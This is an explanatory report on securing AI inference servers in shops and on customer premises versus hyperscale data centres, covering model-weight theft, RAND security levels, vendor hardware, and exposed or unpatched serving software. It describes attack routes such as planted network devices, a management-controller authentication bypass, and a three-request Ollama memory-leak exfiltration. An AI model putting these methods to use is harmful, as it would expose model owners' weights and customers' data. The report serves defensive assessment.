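# Security of AI inference servers at the edge compared with hyperscale data centres

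## Which models run outside data centres, and what can be lost

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as a transcript of a spoken order, a warning that a customer has scanned the wrong item, or an answer to a question. Training is the long and costly process that first sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Inference for the largest models has mostly taken place in hyperscale data centres, very large facilities that cloud companies run for many customers, with their own guards, staff and monitoring. Edge inference takes place on or near the equipment that produces the data. According to Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, the usual reasons for choosing it are cost, a freer choice of model, control over where data goes, shorter delays and the need to keep working without a connection.

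Running a model outside a data centre changes who can physically reach the server. Someone who wants to copy a model from a cloud provider's building has to get past the provider's guards or network defences. In a shop, the key to the back office may be enough. A theft there can affect both the model owner and the site operator, which are often different companies. The model owner holds the rights to the weights and wants them kept secret, while the site operator owns or runs the server and the building. Hardware makers offer a partial solution called confidential computing, which runs a workload so that the machine's operator and its other software cannot read or alter it. Anyone who must approve such a site faces the hard question of how far confidential computing can replace a secure building when an attacker can get hold of the machine.

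### Four places a model can run

In a hyperscale cloud, the provider owns the building and the hardware, and customers send requests over the internet without knowing which machine handles them. A company's own server room has racks with dedicated power and cooling, usually behind a locked door and looked after by an IT department. A closet or back office in a shop has space for a small server or two beside the network equipment, but often nobody on site is responsible for them. Models can also run on small devices such as phones, cameras and checkout terminals. Computer Weekly reports that the fashion retailer H&M's app lets customers search for clothes by photo using TensorFlow Lite, software for running small models on phones.

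From here on, an edge site means a place outside a data centre where a server runs a model close to where data is produced. A shop closet is the clearest example. Server rooms are harder to classify, because "on-premises" covers both a bank's private data centre and a locked room beside a factory floor. In Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres*, Honeywell's technology chief described putting AI servers directly at industrial sites. Model size no longer reliably shows whether a model runs in a data centre either, since Dell says in the same article that its office workstations can support models of up to a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

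### What shops and restaurants run

Most of the models retailers have put in their stores are small and specialised, and public accounts describe their purpose in more detail than their hardware. H&M works with Avassa, an edge software company, on in-store systems that track stock by radio tag and keep running when the connection drops. It also works with Honeywell to adjust lighting, heating and air-conditioning with AI in 90 European stores. Tesco uses cameras and computer vision at its self-checkouts to flag items that customers scan wrongly. McDonald's and IBM began testing a speech model for taking orders at about 100 drive-throughs in 2021. They ended the trial in 2024, after customers posted videos of its mistakes, such as adding bacon to ice cream. Computer Weekly describes all of these systems but doesn't name the servers used for any of them.

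McDonald's has a much larger plan. Google Cloud (2023) said in December 2023 that the chain planned to put Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software for running cloud services outside Google's own buildings, into thousands of restaurants. That would make it one of the largest fleets of edge sites anywhere. It is less certain that the machines are in the restaurants. McDonald's technology chief has since spoken of a platform called Edge that brings AI into its kitchens, but the reporter for RCR Wireless presumed that the servers were in local or regional data centres and said this was unconfirmed. The product name does not show where a machine is, so anyone assessing such a deployment has to ask for its address. Google's smaller Distributed Cloud servers, which McDonald's may or may not use, are easy to carry. Google Cloud gives the weight of the first-generation machine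 as 9 kg.

### Frontier models on customers' premises

Until recently, a company that wanted to use one of the most capable proprietary models had to send its data to a cloud run by the model's owner or a partner. In May 2026 Dell announced an alternative. According to Dell's *Choice Without Compromise*, customers will run Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's proprietary models, on a Dell PowerEdge XE9780 server in their own buildings, using confidential computing. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is to follow with its enterprise platform and latest models.

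Google had already made its Gemini models generally available on customers' premises in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). That release was air-gapped, meaning it had no link to outside networks, and Google offered a connected form as a preview. The products customers can order have lagged behind the announcements, at least for the connected form. Google Cloud's mid-2026 documentation lists only one supported model for that form, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on one machine, the older Dell XE9680 with eight NVIDIA H200 processors. Both differ from what Dell announced in May. Gemini 3 Flash may have reached customers in the air-gapped form, which Google was still promoting in July 2026, when it offered Indian companies Gemini inside their own infrastructure, as The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI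 for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026) reported.

SpaceXAI's Grok is only planned so far. Dell gave no delivery date in May, and Computer Weekly reported that Grok would come to "on-premise or hybrid environments", which leaves open where the weights would be stored. In October 2026 Dell confirmed a different model for its on-premises systems, Beam, from the American developer Reflection. Beam's weights are public, so it doesn't raise the same concerns about theft.

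When Gemini runs on a customer's server, the weights are physically there. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* promises to protect "model weights and prompt data in use", which would be unnecessary if the weights stayed in Google's own cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, while the customer buys and maintains the hardware. The connected version must stay in contact with Google so that Google can check what software is running. If contact fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down. The customer therefore has custody of the machine but is not supposed to be able to read its most valuable contents. NVIDIA, whose processors run the model, calls theft of proprietary weights by the infrastructure's owner the biggest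 risk for a model provider.

OpenAI's arrangement with Dell is different. According to Dell's own post, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, will connect to the Dell platform on which companies store and organise their data, and the two firms will "explore" how it might connect to Dell's AI servers. Dell mentions no transfer of weights. On that description, the model stays with OpenAI, and the customer's concern is presumably the usual one about the data it sends out. Some coverage groups this arrangement with the others. For example, ServeTheHome's *Dell Tech World 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI among the developers that will make frontier models available on-premises.

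This hardware is unsuitable for a closet. According to Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, the Gemini server weighs 113 kg and draws up to 11 kilowatts, several times what a wall socket delivers. It needs a rack switch with a 100-gigabit optical port and enough cooling for that load. Dell calls for a lift-assist cart for servicing, and a Google technician has to visit to install the software. Under the 2025 offer, Dell's technicians likewise install the servers in customers' data centres (*A Partnership Made for Data Control*, 2025). For now, then, proprietary frontier models outside the cloud are being installed in server rooms, and the documented uses in shops are narrow ones such as vision, speech and stock tracking.

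### What there is to lose

Five things at such a site are worth protecting, and an attacker may want only one of them. The first is the model's weights. The second is customer data, such as camera footage, recorded voices, the text of questions and any documents the model consults. The third is the server's credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to reach other systems, which may be all a thief wants from the shop. The fourth is the integrity of the model, meaning that nobody has altered the version its owner approved or the material it draws on. An attacker could alter a checkout model so that it overlooks certain goods. Microsoft points out that an uncompromised machine can still load a poisoned file, so checking the computer does not replace checking the model. The fifth is the machine itself, which has a resale value and whose loss can stop a kitchen or a production line.

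How much it matters to keep weights secret depends on the model. RAND, an American research organisation, makes the case for protecting the weights of frontier models from theft (RAND, 2024). It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with a copy of the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power for inference, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can also use any dangerous abilities the model has without the owner's monitoring or usage limits, and the owner cannot recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, and cites press reports about a Meta model in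 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

The argument no longer applies once the owner has published the weights. RAND excludes such models because securing one copy has no value when anyone can download another. Much of what companies run on their own hardware falls into this group, since Dell's catalogue for on-premises use includes open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.6. If a server running Kimi is stolen, the site operator loses the machine and perhaps its data and credentials, but no secret model. However, a company that has trained an open model further on its own records has made new, unpublished weights, which may reveal information from those records.

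### RAND's attackers and levels

Whether a site is secure enough depends on the attacker, and the later judgements here use the scale from RAND's report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from guessed passwords to armed break-ins. They defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which rank attacks by the resources behind them. Each capacity includes everything the lower ones can do. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each method was for each capacity, from 1 to 5. A security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to withstand the capacity of the same number. RAND's benchmark for each level is a list of measures, and a measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it is meant to stop.

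| Capacity and level | Typical attackers | What the benchmark requires of the building |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | A cloud provider's data centre |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a visitor log |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Guarded or locked at all times; sweeps for intruders and planted devices |
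| OC4, SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | More guards, a full log of access, no devices near the equipment |
| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections |

The levels are cumulative and cover far more than the physical security of the building. SL4 also includes confidential computing to protect the weights while they are in use, and four independent layers of security. RAND judged that SL5 was not achievable at the time of writing.

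RAND published the final report in 2024, after an interim version in 2023. Its revision note lists one change since, in June 2024, which added acknowledgements, corrected the formatting and extended the appendix on attack methods, but left the five capacities and five levels unchanged. RAND expected the benchmarks to need correction over time. Its statements about what was feasible in mid-2024, especially on confidential computing, are the most likely to be out of date.

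The scale has limits at the edge. It measures only protection against theft of the weights, and RAND set integrity and availability aside, so a good score doesn't show that a server is safe from tampering or that customer data is secure. RAND also had frontier models in mind, and reasoned that copying terabytes of weights is easier to notice or prevent. That size gives less protection when a thief can take the drives. The experts also disagreed far more about physical break-ins, supply chains and human spies than about ordinary hacking, so the scale is least settled on the threats that matter most at an unguarded site.

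Even so, it separates the four places sharply. The lowest benchmark, SL1, already assumes a cloud provider's data centre, so a shop closet does not meet it as written. That alone does not rule out the closet, because RAND offers the benchmarks as a starting point and accepts that an organisation may reach the same goal by other means. Insiders are a bigger problem. RAND excludes them from the threats that SL2 addresses and includes them at SL3. To the model owner, any employee of the site operator who can open the door at a customer's site is an insider. By that reasoning, an owner that wants to keep its weights secret there should look for at least SL3.

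## Checking the room: who can reach the server

An assessor can walk the route an intruder would take, from the street to the disk, to check whether a customer's site has the kind of room RAND calls for at SL3.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists things to look for on the way to the server in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. One family of controls deals with physical protection (PE) and another with storage media (MP). PE-2 covers who may enter, PE-3 how the site enforces that permission, PE-6 how it monitors the place, PE-8 its visitor records and PE-16 equipment going in and out. MP-6 covers wiping or destroying media. All six belong to NIST's baseline for low-impact systems, the lightest of its three, so they apply well beyond data centres. NIST leaves many details to the organisation, such as how often to review visitor records.

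### From the fence to the disk

Microsoft gives the fullest public account of how people enter a hyperscale data centre. Its buildings are nondescript and stand behind tall steel and concrete fences, with bollards outside and lighting around the clock. Everyone enters the grounds through one controlled access point, cameras cover the gates, and guards patrol. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, also puts guards on its gates, and according to its *Perimeter Layer*, supervisors watch the guards and visitors by camera. AWS adds that the outer defences vary by location.

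AWS and Microsoft don't give anyone permanent access to their data centres. Under AWS's *Data Center Controls*, an employee applies for access, gives a business reason and names the layer of the building they need to reach. The permission expires after the requested time, even if the person still works for Amazon. Microsoft runs a similar system and checks every quarter whether each person on its list still needs access.

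Microsoft requires two forms of identification at the door, one of them biometric, and again at its most sensitive areas. Wong (2020), in *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, describes a tube-shaped doorway at Google that admits one person at a time, reads their badge and scans their eyes. Admitting one person at a time prevents tailgating, in which an intruder follows an authorised person through an open door. AWS relies on alarms for the same purpose. They sound when someone forces a server-room door, holds it open, enters without authenticating or leaves without badging out.

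Visitors to a Microsoft data centre need advance approval, a signed non-disclosure agreement and proof of identity, and an escort stays with them throughout. Their temporary badges don't unlock anything, and a badge that isn't returned expires within 24 hours.

The search becomes stricter at the server floor. Microsoft sends everyone through a full-body metal detector on the way in and out, allows only approved devices inside, and films the front and back of every rack. The exit scan matters most for model weights, since one of the simplest ways to steal them is to carry out a disk in a pocket. Guards need a PIN and a badge to open the electronic store for metal keys, staff audit the keys daily, and no key may leave the site. If a key is lost, Microsoft may change the locks on one rack or on the whole building.

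Google also plans for an attacker who already has permission to be on the floor. It uses the term "physical-to-logical space" for the stretch from arm's length of a machine to the software running on it. Google says racks in a conventional company data centre stand open, so anyone on the floor can push a USB stick into a front port. On its own machines, it removes or disables exposed ports, locks the remaining ones in firmware (the low-level software built into hardware), and in some cases encloses the racks. Its systems also react to combinations of signals. For example, if a rack door alarm goes off and a server's case opens, the affected software can stop its sensitive services and wipe their data, while the network cuts off the rack and the work moves to other machines. Google concludes that an attacker who reaches a machine cannot extract any data from it, but it offers no test results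 to support this strong claim.

Google tracks each drive by barcode from purchase to destruction. When a drive fails its performance tests, staff take it out of use and overwrite it with zeros. If they can't erase it, they store it securely until they can destroy it. AWS keeps any disk that has held customer data under its own control until staff have wiped or destroyed it using the methods in NIST SP 800-88, a guide to clearing storage media.

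All of this comes from companies describing their own buildings to customers they want to reassure, though outsiders check some of it. According to AWS's *Data Layer*, external auditors test AWS against more than 2,600 requirements over a year, and may watch camera feeds, examine door-control devices and ask staff how they dispose of disks. The number of requirements doesn't show how strong any one control is, so customers who depend on these defences should read the audit reports. They should also ask who owns the building, because Google Cloud keeps some of its servers in other companies' data centres.

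### The same route in a shop

According to NVIDIA's *Edge Computing*, designers of edge systems have to assume that a malicious person could get to the machine. NVIDIA gives the example of a supermarket or large store that keeps its server in the manager's office or an IT closet. It says that often the room may not be locked, and almost anyone can reach the server. NVIDIA cites no survey and sells products for securing such sites, so this is an informed vendor's impression, not a measure of how many shops have the problem. The claim is plausible, though, because shops are open to the public.

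The table compares the two routes and lists NIST's controls where they apply. The right-hand column describes a shop that has added nothing to protect the server. NVIDIA's account supports the entry on the room, and the other entries are inferences from how shops usually work. An assessor should replace these inferences with what is actually there.

| What to check | Hyperscale data centre | Shop with the server in an office or closet |
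|---|---|---|
| Outer boundary (PE-3) | Fence, lighting, guarded gate | Doors open to the public in trading hours, perhaps an alarm at night |
| Permission to enter (PE-2) | Written request with a reason; expires | Anyone with a key, or anyone at all if the room is unlocked |
| Identity check (PE-3) | Badge plus biometric, sometimes one person at a time | Whether staff recognise the face |
| Visitors (PE-8) | Proof of identity, escort, stored record | Often no record that a technician came |
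| Watching the place (PE-6) | Cameras on each rack, control room staffed at all hours | Cameras, if any, more likely to cover tills and aisles |
| The machine itself (PE-3) | Unused ports disabled, some racks enclosed and alarmed | A shelf or small cabinet, with whatever protection the maker built in |
| Equipment in and out (PE-16) | Metal detection, guarded loading dock | Nobody checks a repairer's bag |
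| Old and faulty disks (MP-6) | Tracked, then wiped or destroyed | Up to whoever replaces the drive |

A shop can close some of the gap cheaply by locking the closet, bolting down a steel cabinet, pointing a camera at it, keeping a list of keys and making visiting technicians sign in. These measures deter a passing thief and leave evidence.

A quick response is harder to arrange at a small site. When someone opens a door with an alarm at a Microsoft data centre, a supervisor sees live video and can send a guard who is already on the grounds. A shop's alarm at three in the morning may reach a manager who is asleep several miles away. Google's automatic response also depends on scale, because it moves the job to another machine. A restaurant with one server can wipe it at the first sign of tampering, but a false alarm from a faulty sensor would then stop the kitchen.

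### When the vendor's hardware stands on the customer's site

AWS, Google and Microsoft also supply hardware that brings their cloud services into customers' own buildings. The machines come with some of the protections the providers use in their own data centres, but the customer is responsible for securing the room. AWS technicians install Outposts, racks of AWS servers, wherever the customer chooses. AWS maintains the infrastructure much as it does in its own regions, while the customer is responsible for the rack's physical security. Google's *Security best practices* makes the customer responsible for limiting who can get near its connected Distributed Cloud hardware, the product line on which Gemini runs. For the air-gapped appliance, Google's *Shared responsibility model* commits Google to providing a tamper-resistant device and makes the customer responsible for restricting access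 to it. Dell also makes the customer responsible for restricting physical access for its managed machine-learning service, and recommends cameras and locking cabinets with biometric or card readers.

AWS rates a failure to control access to an Outpost as a high risk and recommends that customers use keys, biometrics and video of the entrances. The common mistakes it lists include letting people in without a reason and not knowing that responsibility for Outposts differs from responsibility for other AWS services.

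One reason for the high rating is a small removable part called the Nitro Security Key. Every server in the rack has one, and the server's stored data can't be decrypted without it. AWS's *Security at the edge* explains that a customer returning a server turns a screw to crush the chip inside the key, which makes the data permanently unreadable. The customer can do this without help and see that it is done. But the key sits on the front of each unit, so an intruder who gets past the rack door could crush the chip in moments, and AWS warns that destroying the key can cause irrevocable loss of data. A thief who took the server would also take the intact key, so protecting the data would then depend on the rest of the encryption design.

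Google's connected hardware has an intrusion sensor that immediately notifies both the customer and Google when someone opens the machine. The firmware disables USB and every other port except Ethernet, and enables them only for servicing. Microsoft's *Security and data protection for Azure Stack Edge Pro 2* covers a family of smaller machines that Microsoft ships to customers. These machines log each opening of the case, which is useful in an investigation, but the log is stored on the device and is lost if the device is stolen. Microsoft also protects the management controller, a small computer inside the server for remote administration, with a password.

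AWS is less clear about Outposts. Its product page says that each rack has built-in tamper detection, but its user guide says only that the equipment "may be equipped" with tamper monitoring. The guide says the monitoring is there to ensure compliance with AWS's service terms, which suggests that it is partly aimed at the customer. A buyer relying on an alarm should ask whether its own rack has one and who receives the alerts.

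An alarm needs a connection to alert a remote operator. Google's connected hardware can keep serving local users for up to seven days after the internet link fails, but Google can't monitor or diagnose the site during that time. It also can't tell whether the cause is a power cut, a fault at the internet provider or a fire. To avoid false alarms, it may not tell the customer until it has confirmed that the problem won't clear up by itself. If an intruder unplugs the network cable first, the break-in therefore looks like a broadband fault for a while. Gemini's virtual machines shut down after 30 minutes without a connection, but ordinary applications on the same kind of hardware don't have that 30-minute limit.

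If Google or its partner repairs a machine on site, the storage media are either held by the customer during the repair or wiped and sent for destruction. Microsoft expects customers to clear their own data before returning a device. For its older rack version, Google gave the customer a key to the doors and kept a copy, so a complete list of keyholders would include the vendor.

The contracts set compensation for lost or damaged hardware and usually for little else. Under Microsoft's *Azure Stack Edge Hardware Additional Terms*, Microsoft continues to own the device, and the customer must compensate Microsoft for loss or damage from delivery until Microsoft's carrier collects the device. Microsoft can also charge a lost-device fee. Replacing a server does nothing about a copied model, so a model owner that puts proprietary weights on someone else's premises needs a contract that states who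 must report a missing machine, how quickly, and who may inspect the room.

### What an intruder gains in a minute, an hour or longer

Someone with a minute at an unprotected server can plug in a malicious USB stick, pull out a network cable or switch the machine off. On many servers, they can also slide a drive out of the front. Encryption limits what a thief can read from the drive, and verified start-up makes it harder to run altered system software, but neither prevents an interruption to the service.

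The intruder may also leave behind a device connected to the network switch, which in a shop closet is often right beside the server. In 2025 Group-IB, a security company, described a criminal group that had connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, to a switch inside a bank that was also used by a cash machine. The device had its own mobile modem, so the attackers could get into the bank's network from outside without passing through its firewall. They were trying to reach the server that handles cash-machine transactions to authorise fraudulent withdrawals, but the attack ended before they succeeded. No AI server was involved, and a single case can't show how common such attacks are, but it does show that criminals will plant hardware when there is money in it.

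Defences against this are simple but easy to forget. iCompaas, a compliance company, lists several in its guidance on NIST SP 800-171, the standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information, including locked wiring closets, locked or disconnected spare network sockets, and cables inside conduit. An attacker can still insert a device into a cable that is already in use, so someone who knows what the closet should contain has to look inside it now and then. With a dated photograph of the correct wiring, a shop manager with no technical training can do this.

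With an hour alone with the machine, an intruder can do much more, such as opening the case, copying the disks and putting them back, or attaching equipment that monitors traffic between processor and memory. NVIDIA says a person with access could also alter the operating system or change drivers, the software that controls hardware. This can be worse than theft because the site operator goes on trusting the server, which may keep collecting customer data for someone else. Intrusion sensors help most here, provided somebody arrives before the hour is up. An assessor can test this by opening the case unannounced and timing the response.

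A thief who takes the server away can work on it for months, using tools too bulky or noisy for a shop. The operator will notice the loss and can then cancel the server's credentials and warn the model owner, but it may not notice immediately. When all the hardware at a site stops responding at the same time, Google treats this as a likely power or network problem, and the theft of a shop's only server would look the same.

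Size affects which attack someone will choose. One person can carry out a 9 kg edge server. The 113 kg machine for Gemini needs lifting equipment, and a full Outposts rack is just over two metres tall and arrives in a crate that needs a loading dock. Inside a large rack, however, the individual servers are only one or two rack units thick (a unit is 4.4 cm) and the drives are smaller still, so a machine's bulk protects it much better than it protects the model weights stored on it.

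### How the odds grow with the number of sites

A chain that puts the same model in every shop has to consider all of its closets together. If each site has a probability p of a breach in a given year, and breaches are independent, the probability of at least one breach among n sites is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1%, or one breach per thousand sites per year. No measured rate supports this figure, and a retailer with records of its own break-ins can substitute a better one.

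With 2,000 sites, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%, and the chain would average two breaches a year. For the chance of any breach to be 1%, each site's annual probability would have to be about 0.0005%, or one breach in roughly 200,000 years.

| Number of sites | Chance of at least one breach a year, at 0.1% per site | Yearly chance per site that keeps the total at 1% |
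|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.002% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 0.0005% |

Locking the closet won't make a shop 200 times safer, so the server itself has to provide the remaining protection. If intruders reach 0.1% of the servers each year, keeping the chance of losing the weights at 1% requires the server's own defences to fail in no more than about one intrusion in 200. Whether encryption and confidential computing can meet that standard depends heavily on who the intruder is. Most burglars want something to sell and would never try to extract a model, but a competent team that came for the weights might succeed far more often than once in 200 attempts.

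Such a team also breaks the formula's assumption of independence, because it doesn't pick shops at random. It can visit a few dozen as a customer and choose the one with the unlocked office. Against that attacker, the fleet is only as secure as its worst site, and an average over all the shops is misleading. Independence also fails if one key opens every cabinet or one contractor installed all the servers, because breaches then tend to come in groups. For the same average rate, that lowers the chance of having any breach in a given year and raises the damage when one happens.

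The chance of at least one breach is the right measure for model weights, because every site holds a complete copy and a thief needs only one. That chance matters less for camera footage or the machines themselves. Two burglaries a year across 2,000 shops may be an ordinary business loss if each exposes only one shop's recordings.

### The case against one large building

The fleet arithmetic seems to favour hyperscale data centres, but it doesn't account for the size of each breach. A model that ran in only five of them could keep its total yearly breach probability at 1% with a probability of about 0.2% at each site, 400 times what each shop could tolerate. But a hyperscale site holds data and running systems for many customers, so a fire, flood, armed attack or corrupt technician there can hurt far more people than a break-in at a shop. It also attracts attackers who would never bother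 with a shop.

The cloud companies reduce part of this risk by spreading the work over several buildings. AWS divides each region into Availability Zones, groups of data centres built to be independent and physically separate. When one zone fails, AWS automatically moves traffic away from it. This works for customers who have set up their systems to use more than one zone, but it helps less against an event that affects a whole region.

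The objection is strong for availability and customer data. If each shop in a chain runs its own checkout model, the other 1,999 shops keep trading after a burglary at one. If the chain moves the model to a single data centre, every checkout may lose it at once when that site or the connection to it fails. Storing footage locally also limits what any one thief can take, provided the shops don't share a password.

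The objection fails for secret weights, because each of 2,000 shops holds a full copy of the model even if it holds only a small part of the customer data. A capable attacker who finds a data centre too difficult can steal the same file from the easiest shop. The data centre's fence therefore does little to protect the weights of a proprietary model that its owner also runs in shops.

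## Checking monitoring, networks and remote administration

An attacker working over the network can try every server in a retail chain without visiting a shop. In retail, software flaws are the most common way in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the American telecoms company, attributes 42% of retail breaches to such flaws, three times the share for misused passwords and other credentials. The figure covers retailers' systems of every kind, not model servers specifically, but a model server usually shares a network with those systems.

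### What a cloud operator records and forbids

AWS keeps a central log of every administrative action on systems that hold customer data. Investigators can trace each action to one person, because team members don't share accounts. A program on each server quickly copies log entries to a system run by the security team, so an intruder can't erase the record by wiping the machine. An alert goes off if that program stops. AWS also says that separate teams run the systems that grant access and those that monitor it, and that sensitive operations need approval from more than one person.

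AWS staff can't log in to the servers that run EC2, its virtual machine rental service. These servers use a design called Nitro. According to AWS, even its most privileged administrators can only send a server a limited set of commands, which AWS logs, and none of them gives access to customer data. AWS admits that this makes some rare faults harder to fix, because engineers have to reproduce them on separate test hardware with the customer's help.

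AWS's Nitro System puts remote control, networking and storage on cards that are physically separate from the processors running customers' work. When a server starts, the main card checks its own software and then the firmware on the rest of the machine, and a security chip keeps the main processors and the management controller from starting until these checks are finished. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the chip also sits between the management controller and the main processor, so AWS can firewall one from the other. AWS can replace Nitro's software while customers' virtual machines keep running, so it doesn't have to wait for a period of low use to fix a flaw. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes a principle that Nitro's components never start outbound connections, so any attempt to open one is a sign of trouble.

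Most of this information comes from AWS itself. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims, though a design review can't confirm that every server is built and run as designed.

Nitro also can't protect customers from their own settings. In 2026 the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers that exposed monitoring data to the internet without requiring a login. Some were at specialist cloud providers. One of these, Voltage Park, had 71 machines exposing the NVIDIA monitoring tool, and customers had installed the tool on all 71, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026).

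A company can get some of these limits on its own premises, because AWS builds Outposts on Nitro too. A company that puts an ordinary server in a shop closet has to arrange the logging, updates and separation itself.

### Management controllers on the shop network

A chain with servers in 2,000 closets can't send a technician whenever one hangs, so it uses each server's management controller to restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. An attacker who takes over the controller can do the same. Because the controller runs beneath the operating system, antivirus software on the server can't detect what happens on the controller.

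In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC, AMI's widely used management-controller product. The controller trusts requests that appear to come from the server it is built into. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, a remote attacker can forge a field in a web request to make it appear to come from that server, and gain full administrative control without a password. The attacker can then install malware, alter firmware, restart the server endlessly or raise voltages until the hardware fails. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

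Attackers have exploited CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in management controllers. On 25 June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, the first flaw of this kind listed there. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a deadline of 16 July for federal agencies to fix it. CISA's listing doesn't show how many attacks there were or whether any hit an AI server.

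Cloud servers can have the same weakness. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious controller firmware could survive on a cloud server after one customer stopped renting the whole machine and another took it over. Nitro's security chip prevents this by stopping the main processors from changing firmware.

At a shop, an assessor should check which devices can reach the login page of the server's management controller by trying to open it from a laptop, first plugged into a spare socket near the tills, then on the staff Wi-Fi and then on the guest Wi-Fi. The page should never load. Even if the management port on the back of the server is empty, the controller may still be reachable, because many controllers can also use the server's ordinary network socket. To fix any exposure, the site operator should put the controller on its own small network that only administrators can reach, replace the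 factory password and install current firmware. Eclypsium says too many organisations neglect all three.

### Inference servers open to the internet

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, it accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) instead describes it as listening on every network connection by default. Its local interface has no login, so anyone who reaches an open server can use its models, copy them or add new ones (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). A connection attempt from outside the shop will show whether a particular server is open.

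Scans for open servers give very different totals. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, found more than 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026 by repeating a search that had found 1,139 the previous September. Part of that rise probably came from better indexing by the search engine. Mysterium VPN looked for a wider range of AI services and found that only 2% had a login gate at the web level, according to Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026). Censys, an internet-scanning company, counted addresses running any of 44 AI products, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026).

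| Source | What the scan counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cornelißen, on a Rapid7 scan | Open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
| insecurestack | Ollama servers in one search, April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Paganini, on Mysterium VPN | Exposed AI endpoints, September 2026 | 36,769 |
| SentinelLABS, with Censys | Different Ollama servers seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Help Net Security, on Censys | Addresses running any of 44 AI products, July 2026 | 267,915 |
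| Cyera | Exposed Ollama servers, estimate, May 2026 | About 300,000 |

SentinelLABS counted many machines that were online only briefly, and saw 36% of them just once. The Censys count is better evidence of growth because it compares the same set of products over time, and it rose 63% in nine months.

The scans don't show how many of these machines are in shops. SentinelLABS placed 56% of the Ollama servers it studied on fixed-line telecom networks, including those of consumer internet providers, which a small shop might well use. When it grouped the same servers differently, 32% were in hyperscale clouds, so renting a machine from a large provider doesn't prevent this mistake.

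Rapid7 saw signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%) of the 7,675 servers it examined. It found models with telltale names, apparently left by outsiders as markers, on 3,091 servers, and models loaded from a bare IP address on 1,817.

Most of these servers run open models such as Llama and Qwen, so secret weights are seldom at risk. The danger is to the data and to the systems the model can use. Nearly half the servers in the SentinelLABS study offered models that can call other software. Cyera found that an attacker could upload a malformed model file to Ollama, which made the program copy parts of its memory into a new model. The attacker could then use Ollama's publishing function to send themselves that model. The attack needed only three requests and no password, and could reveal customers' questions and the keys to other systems.

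Researchers who find a shop's server may not be able to warn its owner. Censys has this problem with industrial control systems, because about 70% of them are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records name the telecoms carrier instead of the owner.

### Slow patching

On 21 April 2026 GitHub, a site where developers share code, published a warning about a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for serving language and image models. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), an attacker tried to exploit the flaw 12 hours and 31 minutes later on a decoy server that the security company had set up. A less visible notice had been on the project's own page for three days, so the attacker may have had longer to prepare. The attack came even though no ready-made attack code was public and LMDeploy is far less popular than Ollama, so running an obscure program offers little safety.

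Better-known inference software has needed urgent fixes too. NVIDIA fixed six flaws in its Triton Inference Server in 2026, one with a severity score of 9.8, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-24206*. PointGuard AI's *vLLM Serving Framework Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution* describes a flaw in vLLM, another popular program, that let attackers run their own code on the server by sending it a specially made media file. A shop that lets customers submit photos to a model would have to accept media files from strangers.

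Verizon found that the median time to deal fully with a flaw in CISA's catalogue was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025. One attack on one decoy doesn't show how soon a typical attacker arrives, but 43 days leaves time for much slower attackers.

Delaying updates can leave AI servers open to attack. In 2026, a criminal campaign infected more than 3,400 servers with cryptocurrency-mining software, and most of them appeared to run outdated AI services such as Ollama or LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models. A fix for the flaw that attackers probably used to get into LiteLLM had been available since April, and they began scanning widely in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*.

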